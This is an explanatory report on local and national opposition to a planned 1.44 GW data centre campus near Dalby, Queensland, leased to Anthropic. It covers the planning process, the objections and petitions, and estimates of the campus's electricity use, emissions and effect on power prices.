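# Local opposition to the Western Downs Digital Park, the data centre planned for Anthropic in Queensland

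## The proposed data centre and who decides on it

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that Zerra DC, a developer based in Singapore, wants to build near the town of Dalby in Queensland, Australia. It would be the largest data centre campus in the country, and its main customer would be Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The local council received 598 written comments on the plan, 595 of which objected or asked for a delay, according to EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026). On 27 November 2026 the Queensland government ordered the council to put off its decision for 60 days.

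A data centre is a building that houses computers people use remotely. Many store files and run business software. An AI data centre holds racks of specialised chips that either train new models or run finished ones to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* repeats a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said the Western Downs campus is for inference. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating large amounts of water. Zerra proposes air cooling, which needs little water because it relies on fans and closed circuits that reuse the same liquid.

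Developers usually describe a data centre's size by its power. The Western Downs Digital Park would have an IT capacity of 1.44 gigawatts (GW), which is the power its computers could draw at any moment, excluding cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, and running at one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. For comparison, Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland's West*, cites AirTrunk's SYD3 campus in western Sydney, which had a planned capacity of a little over 320 megawatts when AirTrunk announced it in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. A single one of the four buildings near Dalby would exceed that. *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*, a note from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, puts 5 GW at three times Australia's entire data centre infrastructure.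 That ratio implies the country has about 1.7 GW today, which this campus would nearly double.

### The site and the plans

The site covers 725.5 hectares at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road in Kogan, about 37 km north-west of Dalby and 250 km from Brisbane. It belongs to the Wambo Cattle Company, which runs a 24,000-head feedlot there and has agreed to the application. Craze reports that the campus would replace the feedlot. The feedlot was still operating in October, with 16,000 cattle feeding, when the mayor, Andrew Smith, drove to the site behind it with a CNN reporter. *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) opens with this visit.

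The site is in cattle country, but there is a lot of heavy electrical equipment nearby. The coal-fired Kogan Creek Power Station is next to it. The Braemar substation, a junction of high-voltage transmission lines, is about 600 metres to the south, and several gas-fired power stations are close by, one of them 1.6 km away. A 275-kilovolt line already crosses the western part of the property. w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), the most detailed press account of the application, explains that the land is also in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which the planning documents describe as a place for major industry that needs to be kept away from homes and other sensitive uses.

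Zerra would build four 360-megawatt data centre buildings in four stages over four to six years. The first stage consists of a 36,000-square-metre building, a large substation and batteries to steady the power supply, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*. Three more buildings of the same floor area would follow. The campus would have its own switching stations to take power from the 275- and 330-kilovolt lines, and underground cables to carry it to the buildings. The plans also include backup generators, internal roads, a concrete batching plant and a temporary village of 1,500 units for construction workers.

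An infrastructure report in the application, by the engineering firm HDR, sets out an electrical design for six buildings and 2.16 GW of IT capacity, while the main planning, economic and transport documents all describe four buildings and 1.44 GW. The transport assessment calls 1,440 megawatts the "ultimate capacity". W.media asked Urbis, the consultancy behind the economic assessment, whether the larger number was a future expansion or a mistake. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* treats the difference as two further buildings that Zerra might add, and the Reuters report that Kanchwala retells gives 2.16 GW as the planned size of the campus. The application now before the council is for four buildings, so 1.44 GW is the right figure for judging it, but the six-building design gives neighbours some reason to wonder whether the campus would stop at four.

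The main reason to build here is electricity. The application lists nearby high-voltage lines among the reasons for choosing the site, and the developer, Zerra, says the surrounding region has about 5.4 GW of generation and storage, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). According to the planning documents, the Western Downs produces more energy than it uses. Data centres in Australia have clustered around Sydney and Melbourne, and w.media describes the project as an attempt to move AI computing to where power is generated, as the operators Iren and Firmus have already begun to do. The site's industrial zoning is another advantage, but the nearest mains water supply is about 15 km away.

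Olivia Shen, who directs the strategic technologies programme at the United States Studies Centre, attributes American companies' interest in Australia to the country's land mass, renewable energy and stable democracy. She also mentions uncertainty over regulation in the United States, "including a lot of local opposition to data centres", though the Western Downs project faces local opposition as well.

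### Developer, investors and tenant

The developer is Zerra DC, which is owned by the investment firm AGP, according to the trade site Baxtel. Zerra has projects in India, Japan and Australia, including a plan for the old Ford factory at Campbellfield in Melbourne. WDDP Pty Ltd, a company that exists for this project, lodged the development application (the request for planning permission) with Western Downs Regional Council.

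Anthropic is the campus's anchor tenant, meaning the main customer whose commitment to use a building makes it worth financing. Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) describes it this way, but *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), from Australia's national news agency AAP, calls the campus a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic. The evidence that Anthropic is a tenant comes from one of the investors, the listed Australian property company Dexus. When Dexus announced the project in September, it said that its majority-owned business Australian Data Centres held 25% of a consortium with Macquarie Capital and Zerra, and that Anthropic had signed a lease, according to the Dow Jones report in Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026). Anthropic was not listed among the owners.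 Macquarie has since bought a stake of undisclosed size in Zerra itself.

Anthropic would rent the data centre, but it is easy to mistake the company for the builder or a partner in the project. Zerra and Anthropic issued a joint statement about the state's order, and an earlier AAP story, *Boom or bust?* (2026), said Anthropic had struck a deal with the Queensland government to build the centre. Anthropic has also arranged to rent other sites. In the United States, Macquarie and the Singaporean fund GIC will pay for and own a set of new data centres while Anthropic pays rent, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

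Anthropic is too large a tenant to be uninvolved in the project, though. According to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026), the *Australian Financial Review* obtained confidential tender documents in July. In them, Anthropic sought a long-term partner to deliver an Australian campus of more than 1.4 GW, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. The planned Western Downs campus is almost exactly that size, but Anthropic's Australian subsidiary has agreed to lease only the first stage, which is 360 megawatts, or a quarter of the campus. Anthropic hopes to start using that stage in 2027, but the full campus would take four to six years to build, far too long to meet the tender's target.

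The council received the application on 16 August 2026, according to the register cited in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic was publicly named a month later, on Wednesday 16 September, when the premier, David Crisafulli, told the Queensland parliament that the company had that day signed "an historic agreement for their first Australian data centre" (*Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, Dunya News, 2026, from Reuters). Dexus made its disclosure to investors on the same date (*Australian Data Centres*, Dexus, 2026). A petition against the campus had been gathering signatures since August, so opposition began before Anthropic was publicly named as the tenant.

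### What it would cost

Press reports give three prices, one of which is a typing error. AAP's December story twice gives the price of the campus as "$32 million", but its September story gave "$32 billion", and even one 360-megawatt building would cost far more than $32 million.

The other two prices are a construction cost and a valuation. The economic assessment in the application estimates the construction cost at A$14.5 billion before goods and services tax, or about A$16 billion with it. Real Estate Source reports that A$31.9 billion, which many outlets round to A$32 billion, is the value of the campus at full build-out. Real Estate Source does not break down the A$17.4 billion difference between that value and the pre-tax construction cost. Much of the difference might be equipment inside the buildings or the two extra buildings in the HDR report, but this is guesswork. A$14.5 billion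 is the better measure of the building work because it comes from an application document with a stated scope. The A$32 billion that politicians and headlines use is best read as a developer's valuation of the finished campus.

### Council, state and federal government

Western Downs Regional Council will decide the application as the assessment manager under Queensland's Planning Act 2016. It judges the proposal against the Act and its own planning scheme, and can approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it. WDDP is asking for permission to use the land for "research and technology industry" (the data centres), workers' accommodation and the concrete plant. The application has to go through impact assessment, in which anyone may lodge a written submission that the council must take into account. Smith is openly excited about the jobs, but he told AAP that the council could not approve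 or reject a development on the number of jobs it creates. He has also said that the council has no deadline.

Queensland's planning minister, currently Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie, can intervene in a council's handling of a development application on the basis of "state interests", which are matters important to the whole state. His two main options are to issue a ministerial direction on how or when the council handles the application, which leaves the decision with the council, and to call in the application and decide it himself. The freeze ordered on 27 November was a direction, so the decision remains with the council for now.

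Bleijie's government has its own interests in the project. Its premier announced the Anthropic lease in parliament and promised it would bring jobs and electricity to the state. Zerra says it will arrange its power supply with the Queensland government and Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs the high-voltage network. A state review of the project is therefore a review by one of its promoters, which does not make it worthless but is a reason to read its result with care.

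The federal government has a narrower say, through two checks, the first of which is environmental. Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act, a developer refers a large project to the National Environmental Protection Agency, which decides whether it is likely to do significant harm to things that national law protects, such as threatened species and listed wetlands. If so, the project is a "controlled action" and needs a full federal assessment. In late November, the agency decided that this project did not need one. The developer's referral did not cover power demand, water use or emissions, according to a report by the property news site Mingtiandi that Voltgrid News summarises. The decision therefore did not address residents' concerns about the power grid or their bores.

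The second check is on foreign investment. Anthropic's lease depends on approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the federal treasurer on whether foreign companies may take on Australian assets. If the lease were refused, the campus would lose its anchor tenant, but the planning application would not be affected and Zerra could look for another tenant.

The federal government may get a larger role. In a memorandum of understanding with the government, Anthropic has already committed to align any Australian operations with the expectations of data centre developers that the government published on 23 March 2026 (Ayres and Charlton, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*). The memorandum is not a law, but in August the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said his government would seek to pass laws that set minimum national standards for data centres' use of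 water and energy, and rules to keep them away from homes, schools and prime farmland. The government has said its restrictions on resource use will begin in 2027. Until then, only the council or the state could refuse the Western Downs Digital Park permission because of the water or electricity it would use.

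## Who objected and how they organised

Two groups have spoken in the press for local residents. Western Downs Says Pause is a community group represented by Angela Prenzler. Save our Darling Downs is a farmers' group named after the farming country around Dalby, where its spokesperson, Liza Balmain, farms. The Climate Council, a national organisation that campaigns on climate change, has also criticised the project, and Greens politicians have attacked data centres or Anthropic more generally. Several hundred other people wrote to the local council and almost 25,000 signed a petition, but the press has named hardly any of them.

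### What the groups asked for

Western Downs Says Pause wants a delay. In the statement that AAP quoted in December, Prenzler's reason was that there is "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce the effects of a project this large. She is right that no law written for data centres would restrain this one, because the national laws that Albanese promised do not exist yet, but the council can still refuse the campus under general planning law. Her argument supports waiting for a data centre law, but not refusing a campus that would comply with it.

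Balmain's position is less settled. AAP quoted her the day after the premier announced the lease. She was alarmed by the campus's demand for energy and water and said there were "many unanswered questions", such as exactly where the water would come from. She believed people would have been more willing "to put the brakes on" when the 2019 drought was at its worst, but the region had enjoyed five good seasons since then. Her remarks suggest she wanted answers before a decision, and AAP did not quote her asking the council to refuse the application.

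The Climate Council objected to the greenhouse gas emissions from the electricity the campus would use. AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026) describes a later estimate by the Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative of the pollution from nine proposed Australian data centres. The two groups assumed that governments would let the centres run without any renewable energy requirement. A binding requirement would presumably answer much of the Climate Council's objection, since the emissions depend on where the power comes from.

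Michael Berkman, a Greens member of the Queensland parliament, criticised both major parties for their commitment to the data centre "boom" in a speech on 27 August, three weeks before the premier named Anthropic. In the speech, published as *Speech on AI data centres* (Berkman, 2026), he also said the premier had just revealed that Queensland would opt out of national rules on renewable energy for data centres. If so, that would weaken the case for pausing the campus until national rules exist, because some of those rules might not apply in Queensland.

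None of the named local groups is on record as demanding outright refusal. The petition comes closest, as AAP describes it as "opposing" the data centre. An unknown share of the people who wrote to the council also wanted the project stopped.

The difference between delay and refusal may be smaller in practice than it sounds. A pause of a few months for further studies could fit around Anthropic's hope of starting in 2027, at a cost. A pause until parliament has passed national laws and the government has written the detailed standards could last long enough for the anchor tenant to look elsewhere. Some people who sign a petition for a pause may understand this, while others who sign it may be willing to accept the campus if it came with enforceable limits on water and power.

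### The submissions

Of the 598 submissions on the project, 595 either opposed it or asked for a delay until the developers had cleared certain environmental hurdles, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). Two supported the project and one was neutral. The count comes from a document lodged by representatives of the developer, Zerra, which supports its accuracy because Zerra had no motive to exaggerate the opposition.

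Reuters did not report how many of the 595 people asked the council to refuse the campus and how many would be content with more studies.

The headline's word "residents" is also imprecise. About a third of the submissions, or roughly 200, came from people who lived within 200 km of the site. The other 400 or so came from people who lived further away or whose location the filing did not identify. A 200 km radius around Kogan excludes Brisbane but includes Toowoomba, a city with several times the population of the Western Downs, so the number of submissions from the council's own area could be well below 200.

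A council speaker told a Queensland Parliament hearing in May 2024 that the Western Downs has 35,000 people. Even if all 200 of the nearer submissions came from there, that would be about 0.6% of the population.

Outsiders did not produce the lopsided result, because people from the wider region who made submissions were about as negative as everyone else who did. All but three submissions objected to the project or asked for a delay. Even if all three exceptions came from people within 200 km, about 197 of the 200 submissions from that area, or more than 98%, would still have opposed the project or favoured delaying it.

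The ratio doesn't measure the opinions of people who did not write. People who favour a new data centre have little reason to write to the council, particularly when the mayor and the premier are already publicly enthusiastic, while objectors write because they want to prevent a decision. Almost any contested development would attract more critics than supporters through this process, but two supporters in 598 is still very few for a project that is supposed to bring a thousand permanent jobs.

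A recent planning dispute in Dalby helps show the scale of the opposition. The Western Downs Regional Council wanted to build a cultural and tourism centre in Thomas Jack Park, and a resident, Katrina Cameron, petitioned the state parliament to make the council ask residents whether the park should host large buildings. Her petition recorded that 1,122 residents had signed an earlier petition against the plan and that 747 had answered the council's survey (Cameron, 2025). The number of local participants was several times the number of submissions from within 200 km about the Digital Park, the largest proposed data centre in Australia. The comparison is rough, because writing a submission takes more work than signing a petition or filling in a survey, but it makes district-wide opposition to the campus seem unlikely.

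A poll would be better evidence of local opinion, but nobody appears to have published one for the Western Downs. The visible supporters are the developer and its investors, the tenant, the landowner who agreed to the application, the premier and the mayor, all of whom have a direct role in the project or in government. No organised group of local supporters has made itself known, though many local business owners or job seekers may well favour the campus.

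The content of the submissions matters more than their number, since the council does not decide by counting them. In its filing, the developer accepted that a "significant number" raised "reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and the project's scale, which suggests it did not consider the objections ignorant or irrelevant. Reuters later added a response from a Zerra spokesperson, who said the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops". The company was expanding its community engagement and planned to report the changes that the public had demanded. Anthropic declined to comment.

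### The petition

Despite its size, the petition is weaker evidence of what the district thinks, because most of its signatories very likely live elsewhere. AAP reported in December that it had gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August, but did not say where people could sign it or whether signatories had to live in the region. If all of them lived in the Western Downs, they would make up seven in ten of its inhabitants, including children. The park petition, on a matter that only local people had much reason to care about, gathered 1,122 signatures.

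A petition to the Tasmanian parliament about the spread of data centres, *AI Data Facilities in Tasmania* (Melvin, 2026), was open only to Tasmanian residents and closed at the end of August with 10,314 signatures. That figure measures opinion in a defined population, even though the signatories chose themselves. The Western Downs petition was not limited to residents, so its total can show that opposition to the campus spread well beyond Dalby, but not how many people in Dalby oppose it.

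People outside the region are entitled to object, because Queensland's electricity grid serves the whole state and emissions spread beyond Kogan. But Prenzler cited the petition while calling on the state government to listen to locals, and 200 submissions from the surrounding region are better evidence of local opinion than 25,000 signatures from unknown addresses.

### Why official promises met with distrust

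The headline of Whiteman's October report from Dalby referred to "a deep well of distrust". Balmain had given one reason for distrust the month before, saying that the extra water for the campus and for a growing town was "all being based on assurances from the premier and the council". Those assurances came from politicians who had already welcomed the project. When she spoke, the premier had just celebrated the lease in parliament, and the council had not finished assessing the application.

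Her group, Save our Darling Downs, had already been through a long, similar dispute over coal seam gas, which is methane that companies release from underground coal by pumping water out of the seams. The Western Downs has been one of the centres of the industry since the 2010s. The group campaigned against Arrow Energy, a joint venture of Shell and PetroChina that planned to extend its Surat Gas Project onto farmland that the group called priority agricultural land. Grain Central's *Save Our Darling Downs opens office in Dalby* (2024) reported that Balmain opened a volunteer-run office in Dalby's main street in July 2024, three doors from Arrow's own. When the data centre was proposed two years later, the region already had a farmers' group with campaign experience and a spokesperson journalists could contact.

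The earlier dispute was about groundwater, which is close to what worries Balmain now. She farms near Cecil Plains, south of Dalby, and in 2024 she and other farmers declared their properties "gasfield free" in a campaign by Lock the Gate, an alliance of farmers and environmentalists. "If anything were to happen to that water, there's no reversing the impact," she said then, according to InDaily Queensland's *Queensland farmers shut the gate on coal seam gas with ‘gasfield free’* (2024). Anyone who reasons that way will want proof before construction starts, because a promise to fix problems later offers little protection against permanent damage.

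Regulators also have a credibility problem in the gas districts, at least among environmentalists. DDEC's *Coal Seam Gas in South West Queensland*, a summary by a regional environment group, says about 8,600 wells had been drilled across inland Queensland by 2020 and argues that doubts about enforcement continue to weaken the community's confidence that farming and gas can coexist. The council's speaker at the 2024 parliamentary hearing, by contrast, called the Western Downs the "energy capital of Queensland" and said successful coexistence was visible there every day.

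GISERA, a research alliance between the national science agency CSIRO, governments and the gas industry, supported four surveys of the region between 2014 and 2024. GISERA's *Perceptions of coal seam gas in Queensland 2014–24* (2025) found that attitudes to the industry became more positive over the decade. A companion report, *Trends in community wellbeing in Queensland 2014–24* (2025), found that by 2024 most participants thought their region was coping well with gas or had changed for the better. These findings suggest that gas did not teach the district to distrust big projects.

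The gas industry's part in GISERA is a reason for some caution about the surveys, but they are the only measurements of general opinion available. They fit the facts reasonably well if the distrust is concentrated among particular people and in particular places. Cecil Plains is outside the Western Downs council area, in a district where Arrow had not yet expanded, and farmers who expect hundreds of new wells nearby may feel differently from townspeople who have lived with the industry for ten years. Balmain did not mention gas in the remarks AAP quoted in September. She and her group link the two campaigns, but that hardly shows that the several hundred people who wrote submissions connected them too.

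A smaller grievance, distrust of the council, predates Zerra's application. Cameron complained in the petition that the council had ignored the 1,122 signatures against the Thomas Jack Park building and was going ahead without clear public consent. This was one resident's account of a dispute unrelated to data centres, and nobody has publicly connected it to the data centre, but it shows that some people in Dalby already doubted the council would act on what they told it.

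### The campus, the company or AI

The timing of the submissions suggests that naming Anthropic drew more of them. The project named Anthropic as its tenant on 15 September, according to Reuters, a day before the premier's speech. The log of public comments recorded only five objections in the month before the naming. The other 593 submissions arrived between the naming and 11 November, when the council stopped accepting them.

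The surge after Anthropic was named is weaker evidence of hostility to the company than it looks. The name became public alongside a speech in parliament, a price of A$32 billion and national news coverage, which introduced the Western Downs Digital Park to people who had never heard of it. The later period was also about twice as long as the earlier one and included a deadline, and people tend to write close to deadlines. An equally large lease by a less famous company might have produced a similar surge.

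Most of the reasons objectors gave concerned the site and its surroundings. Reuters lists water, electricity demand and prices, noise, road damage from construction traffic, and housing pressure, but not AI or Anthropic. Prenzler and Balmain also talked about impacts and resources, and nothing AAP quoted from either of them was specific to AI or Anthropic.

Hostility to AI could be more common among the submitters than the published reasons suggest. The council judges an application on the use of the land and its effects, so a submission about traffic has a chance of influencing the decision, while one about the dangers of AI has almost no chance. An objector who disliked AI would therefore have good reason to write about traffic. The developer's representatives also had a reason to concentrate on planning matters when they summarised the submissions. The full text of the submissions, or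 interviews, would be needed to establish how common hostility to AI was.

Objections to Anthropic itself have come from national politics. In July, after the first reports that the company wanted 1.4 GW of Australian capacity, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, accused it of lobbying to weaken Australia's copyright laws. She said AI companies should pay for the material they use in training. Her party published her statement as *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (Australian Greens, 2026). A data centre in Kogan would not change copyright law, but Hanson-Young took the company's plans to build as an occasion to raise a dispute that was already under way.

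### Campaigns elsewhere in Australia

People outside Dalby have also called for a pause. At the end of August, the environmental protest group Sydney Knitting Nannas and Friends, in *Pause data centre projects* (2026), urged supporters to tell the prime minister to "hit pause on data centres until real protections are the law". Prenzler made a similar argument using the same verb. Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reported that some councils wanted developments halted until national standards were ready. On Queensland's Sunshine Coast, a petition titled *Stop the data AI centre developments in QLD Australia* asks all three levels of government to suspend approvals for large AI data centres until they have fully assessed the effects.

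Other campaigns want data centres refused outright. The closest match to the Western Downs project is a 1.4 GW campus that CDC has proposed for farmland at Gregadoo, near Wagga Wagga in New South Wales. It would also have four buildings and would cost A$15 billion, close to the estimated construction cost at Kogan. The petition *Stop the proposed Gregadoo data centre* asks the authorities to reject it and complains that the developer chose the area for its electricity connection, which is also Zerra's main reason for choosing Kogan. The Gregadoo campaigners can point to homes near the site, with three reportedly within 500 metres and nine nearby. Outright refusal is harder to argue for at Kogan because the site is zoned for industry.

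Objectors at Kogan also had a formal way to be heard, which objectors elsewhere in Queensland do not always have. In Ipswich, west of Brisbane, *NO DATA CENTRES IN IPSWICH* opposes a proposal at Swanbank that is subject to a different planning process, called code assessment. The council checks such an application against fixed rules, and the applicant does not have to notify the public or invite submissions. If the Western Downs application had been code assessed, the 595 objections and requests for delay would not have been officially counted.

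The Ipswich and Gregadoo petitions both belong to a collection on the website Change.org that calls for a halt to data centres in Australia and New Zealand. By November, campaigners in Melbourne claimed 197,000 signatures nationally, including more than 34,000 in the state of Victoria, in *stop the clyde north data center development*, which also advertised a rally in Melbourne on 14 November. The national total combines separate petitions, so anyone who signed several may be counted more than once.

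People in the Western Downs could read about successes by these campaigns while their own comment period was open. Goodman Group scrapped a roughly A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after a public backlash, and NextDC delayed a project in Melbourne amid residents' concerns about its energy use, according to Reuters. In November the property company Stockland dropped its plan for a data centre at Arncliffe, in Sydney, under pressure from the group Stop the Cooks River AI Project. All three were city projects with many neighbours, so they don't show whether objectors could stop a campus as remote as the one at Kogan.

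City victories could make things harder for the regions, because a developer that loses a suburban site may look for land further out. Hundreds of people rallied in Parramatta, in western Sydney, on 5 December. The organisers wanted partly to answer the charge that they only wanted data centres in somebody else's backyard. Paddy Gibson, a member of the Cooks River group, told AAP that they did not want to push the buildings into the regions: "We want to stop them nationwide. We want a moratorium." The groups and places AAP listed at the rally were all from New South Wales. Gibson also goes further than Prenzler, who wants the government to write rules before it allows the Kogan campus. He said of data centres in general that "we don't want them anywhere".

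## Electricity: demand, bills and emissions

In September, Liza Balmain told AAP that one of her unanswered questions about the campus was "exactly how it will be powered". Other objectors wrote to the council about its demand for electricity and its effect on prices, and the Climate Council objected to the pollution. These complaints reflect fears that Queensland will run short of power, that households will pay for the shortage, and that coal and gas plants will burn more fuel to cover it. Addressing one of these fears may not address the others. If Zerra paid for a new gas-fired power station, for example, the station would ease the shortage and probably the pressure on prices, but it would add to emissions.

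### 1.44 or 2.16 gigawatts

Press reports give the size of the campus as either 1.44 GW or 2.16 GW, and the larger number can mean two different things.

The computers in the four planned buildings could draw 1.44 GW, or 360 MW per building. The whole campus would need more, because fans, pumps and lights also use electricity and transformers lose some of it as heat. Air cooling increases this overhead because it takes more power than evaporative cooling, though it saves water. According to w.media, HDR's infrastructure report describes a six-building design with 2.16 GW of computers and a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which is 1.5 times the figure for the computers. GVA measures the load that cables and transformers must carry, which is never smaller than the useful power in gigawatts. The substation planned for the first stage has the same ratio, at 540 megavolt-amperes for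 one 360 MW building, according to Real Estate Source. At this ratio, four buildings would need 2.16 GVA.

Two extra buildings would raise the computers' load by half, from 1.44 GW to 2.16 GW. The engineers' allowance for cooling, overheads and spare capacity also adds half, so the peak for four buildings is the same figure. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a peak of 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls". The computers in four halls account for only 1.44 GW, so by that description the rest must be cooling and overheads. Where a report mentions six buildings, 2.16 GW is the computers' load after a later expansion, and the peak for the whole site would be closer to 3.24 GW.

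The daily figure supports this reading. MacroBusiness reports that the finished campus could use up to 47 GWh a day, which is an average draw of about 1.96 GW, or 91% of the 2.16 GW peak. At full load, the computers in four buildings would use only 1.44 GW of that, leaving 0.52 GW for everything else, an overhead of 36%.

That overhead is high for a new data centre. Google reports overheads of around 10% across its sites, although air cooling through a Queensland summer would take more. The computers are also unlikely to run at full capacity all day, especially if the campus is for inference, where the load rises and falls with the number of people using the service. If the computers averaged 80% of their capacity and the overhead was 25%, the campus would draw 1.44 GW on average and use 34.6 GWh a day. Both percentages are plausible guesses, but they suggest that 47 GWh is closer to the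 maximum than to the likely daily use.

Even the lower number would be unusually large for a single customer. The Climate Council's *Pollution Pipeline* (2026) describes the Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales as Australia's largest energy user. The smelter draws just under 1 GW.

### A fifth or a quarter of the state's electricity

MacroBusiness describes 47 GWh as about a quarter of Queensland's daily consumption, which it puts at around 170 GWh, though those figures give about 28%. In September, the clean energy news site Renew Economy reported a lower estimate from analysts, who thought the campus could take as much as a fifth of the state's grid (Hannam 2026, *Bowen test*).

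The two fractions are compatible because there are two ways to reach roughly a fifth. At a constant 1.44 GW, the computers alone, without overheads, would use 34.6 GWh a day, which is 20% of Queensland's current 170 GWh. Alternatively, adding the campus's 47 GWh to the state's consumption gives a total of 217 GWh a day, of which the campus would use 22%. The comparison with today's consumption is more useful for judging how much extra supply the state would need, and it gives a range from a fifth to somewhat more than a quarter.

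MacroBusiness also equates the campus with 1.5 million average households, which looks too low. According to *Pollution Pipeline*, 50 terawatt-hours a year is over two-thirds of what all Australian homes use. That puts their total use at roughly 75 terawatt-hours, or 7 megawatt-hours for each of about 11 million homes. At 47 gigawatt-hours a day, the campus would use 17.2 terawatt-hours a year, enough for well over two million homes, about as many as Queensland has.

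All these figures are for the finished campus. Anthropic has agreed to lease only the first building. Its share of the 47 GWh a day would be just under 12 GWh, or 7% of what Queensland uses now.

### Testing the Climate Council's claims

The day after the premier announced the lease, the Climate Council said the campus would use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents and add 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year. AAP reported these figures without the assumed load or emissions rate, but both can be estimated from them.

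The claim that the campus could use three times as much electricity as Brisbane's residents holds up if it refers to what they use at home. If Australian homes use 75 terawatt-hours a year and the country has about 28 million people, each person uses about 2.7 megawatt-hours at home. Brisbane's 1.4 million residents would then use 3.8 terawatt-hours. Three times that is 11.3 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of 1.3 GW, slightly less than the campus's computers alone could draw. Brisbane's offices, factories, shops and trains also use electricity, so the campus would use far less than three times as much as the whole city.

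The Climate Council's estimate of 6.6 million tonnes, divided by the same 11.3 terawatt-hours, gives 0.58 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Queensland's grid, which still runs mostly on coal, emits roughly 0.7 tonnes on average, so the Council seems to have assumed either a somewhat cleaner future grid or a smaller load. Its November estimate in *Pollution Pipeline* is higher, at 8.3 million tonnes a year, which it says is more than the Stanwell coal power station emits. Emitting that much at 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour would take an average draw of 1.35 GW.

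Neither estimate looks too high. The table applies today's approximate emissions rate to each of the loads above, assuming the campus takes all its power from the grid and nobody builds anything new to supply it.

| Load | Average draw | Use per day | Share of Queensland's 170 GWh | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First building, at a quarter of the reported use | 0.49 GW | 11.8 GWh | 7% | 3.0 million tonnes |
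| Four buildings, 1.44 GW constantly | 1.44 GW | 34.6 GWh | 20% | 8.8 million tonnes |
| Four buildings, reported maximum use | 1.96 GW | 47 GWh | 28% | 12.0 million tonnes |
| Four buildings, 2.16 GW constantly | 2.16 GW | 51.8 GWh | 30% | 13.2 million tonnes |

The Climate Council's estimate of 8.3 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 assumes that new solar, wind and storage do not match the campus's demand. This assumption is the estimate's weak point, because enough new renewable supply would prevent most of those emissions. The Council published the estimate as part of a campaign for a rule requiring such supply, and it describes what could happen without one.

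An average emissions rate could also understate the pollution the campus causes per megawatt-hour in its first years. Wind and solar farms generally produce whatever the weather allows, so they can't increase their output when a new customer arrives. Other plants have to, and at night in Queensland those are mostly coal and gas. The average itself should be lower by 2035. *Pollution Pipeline* notes that renewables and storage already supply more than 45% of the electricity in Australia's main grid, nearly twice their share six years ago.

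The Western Downs proposal accounts for about a fifth of the 39.7 million tonnes of emissions that the report attributes to nine large data centres. The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) reports that seven of the nine would connect to the grid and two would have their own gas-fired power stations. Chris Briggs, research director at the Institute for Sustainable Futures, told the reporter that data centres could reverse the clean-up of Australia's power system or, "if it's done right", accelerate it.

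### How the campus could change other people's bills

A large new user affects other customers' bills in two ways, through the wholesale price of electricity and through the cost of the network.

Queensland belongs to the National Electricity Market, which joins the eastern and southern states. Generators offer power at different prices, and every five minutes the market operator accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough to meet demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for everybody. Suppose Queensland needs 6 GW one evening without the campus. Generators offer 7 GW at A$60 per megawatt-hour or less, and the only other offers are from gas plants at A$130. The price is then at most A$60. If the campus draws another 1.96 GW, demand rises to almost 8 GW, the gas plants set the price, and every buyer in the state pays A$130. At midday, when solar power is plentiful,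 the campus might hardly move the price.

Higher wholesale prices reach household bills slowly and only in part, because retailers buy much of their electricity in advance and a large part of each bill pays for poles and wires.

The best-known estimates cover the whole data centre industry. The Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* estimates that wholesale electricity prices in Queensland will rise 14% by 2035 if governments do not require data centres to power their growth with renewable energy. The estimated increases are as high as 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria. *Pollution Pipeline* cites a 20% rise across the main grid, from modelling by the consultancy Baringa. Baringa also studied data centres for *Getting the balance right* (2025), a report from the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a federal investment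 body.

A 14% rise in wholesale prices would raise household bills by much less than 14%. A household with a A$2,000 annual bill, a third of it for wholesale electricity, would pay about A$90 more, or just under 5%, if the retailer passed on the full increase. The campus would cause only part of that increase, though perhaps a large part in Queensland because of its size. Factories that spend a larger share of their budget on electricity would be affected more.

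The wholesale price could also fall. If the campus paid for new wind and solar farms that produced as much over a year as it used, those farms would often produce more than the campus was using. The surplus would push prices down for other people. On a still night, however, the farms would produce little and the campus would still need its full supply. The Climate Council therefore argues that data centres need new storage "from day one" as well as new generation.

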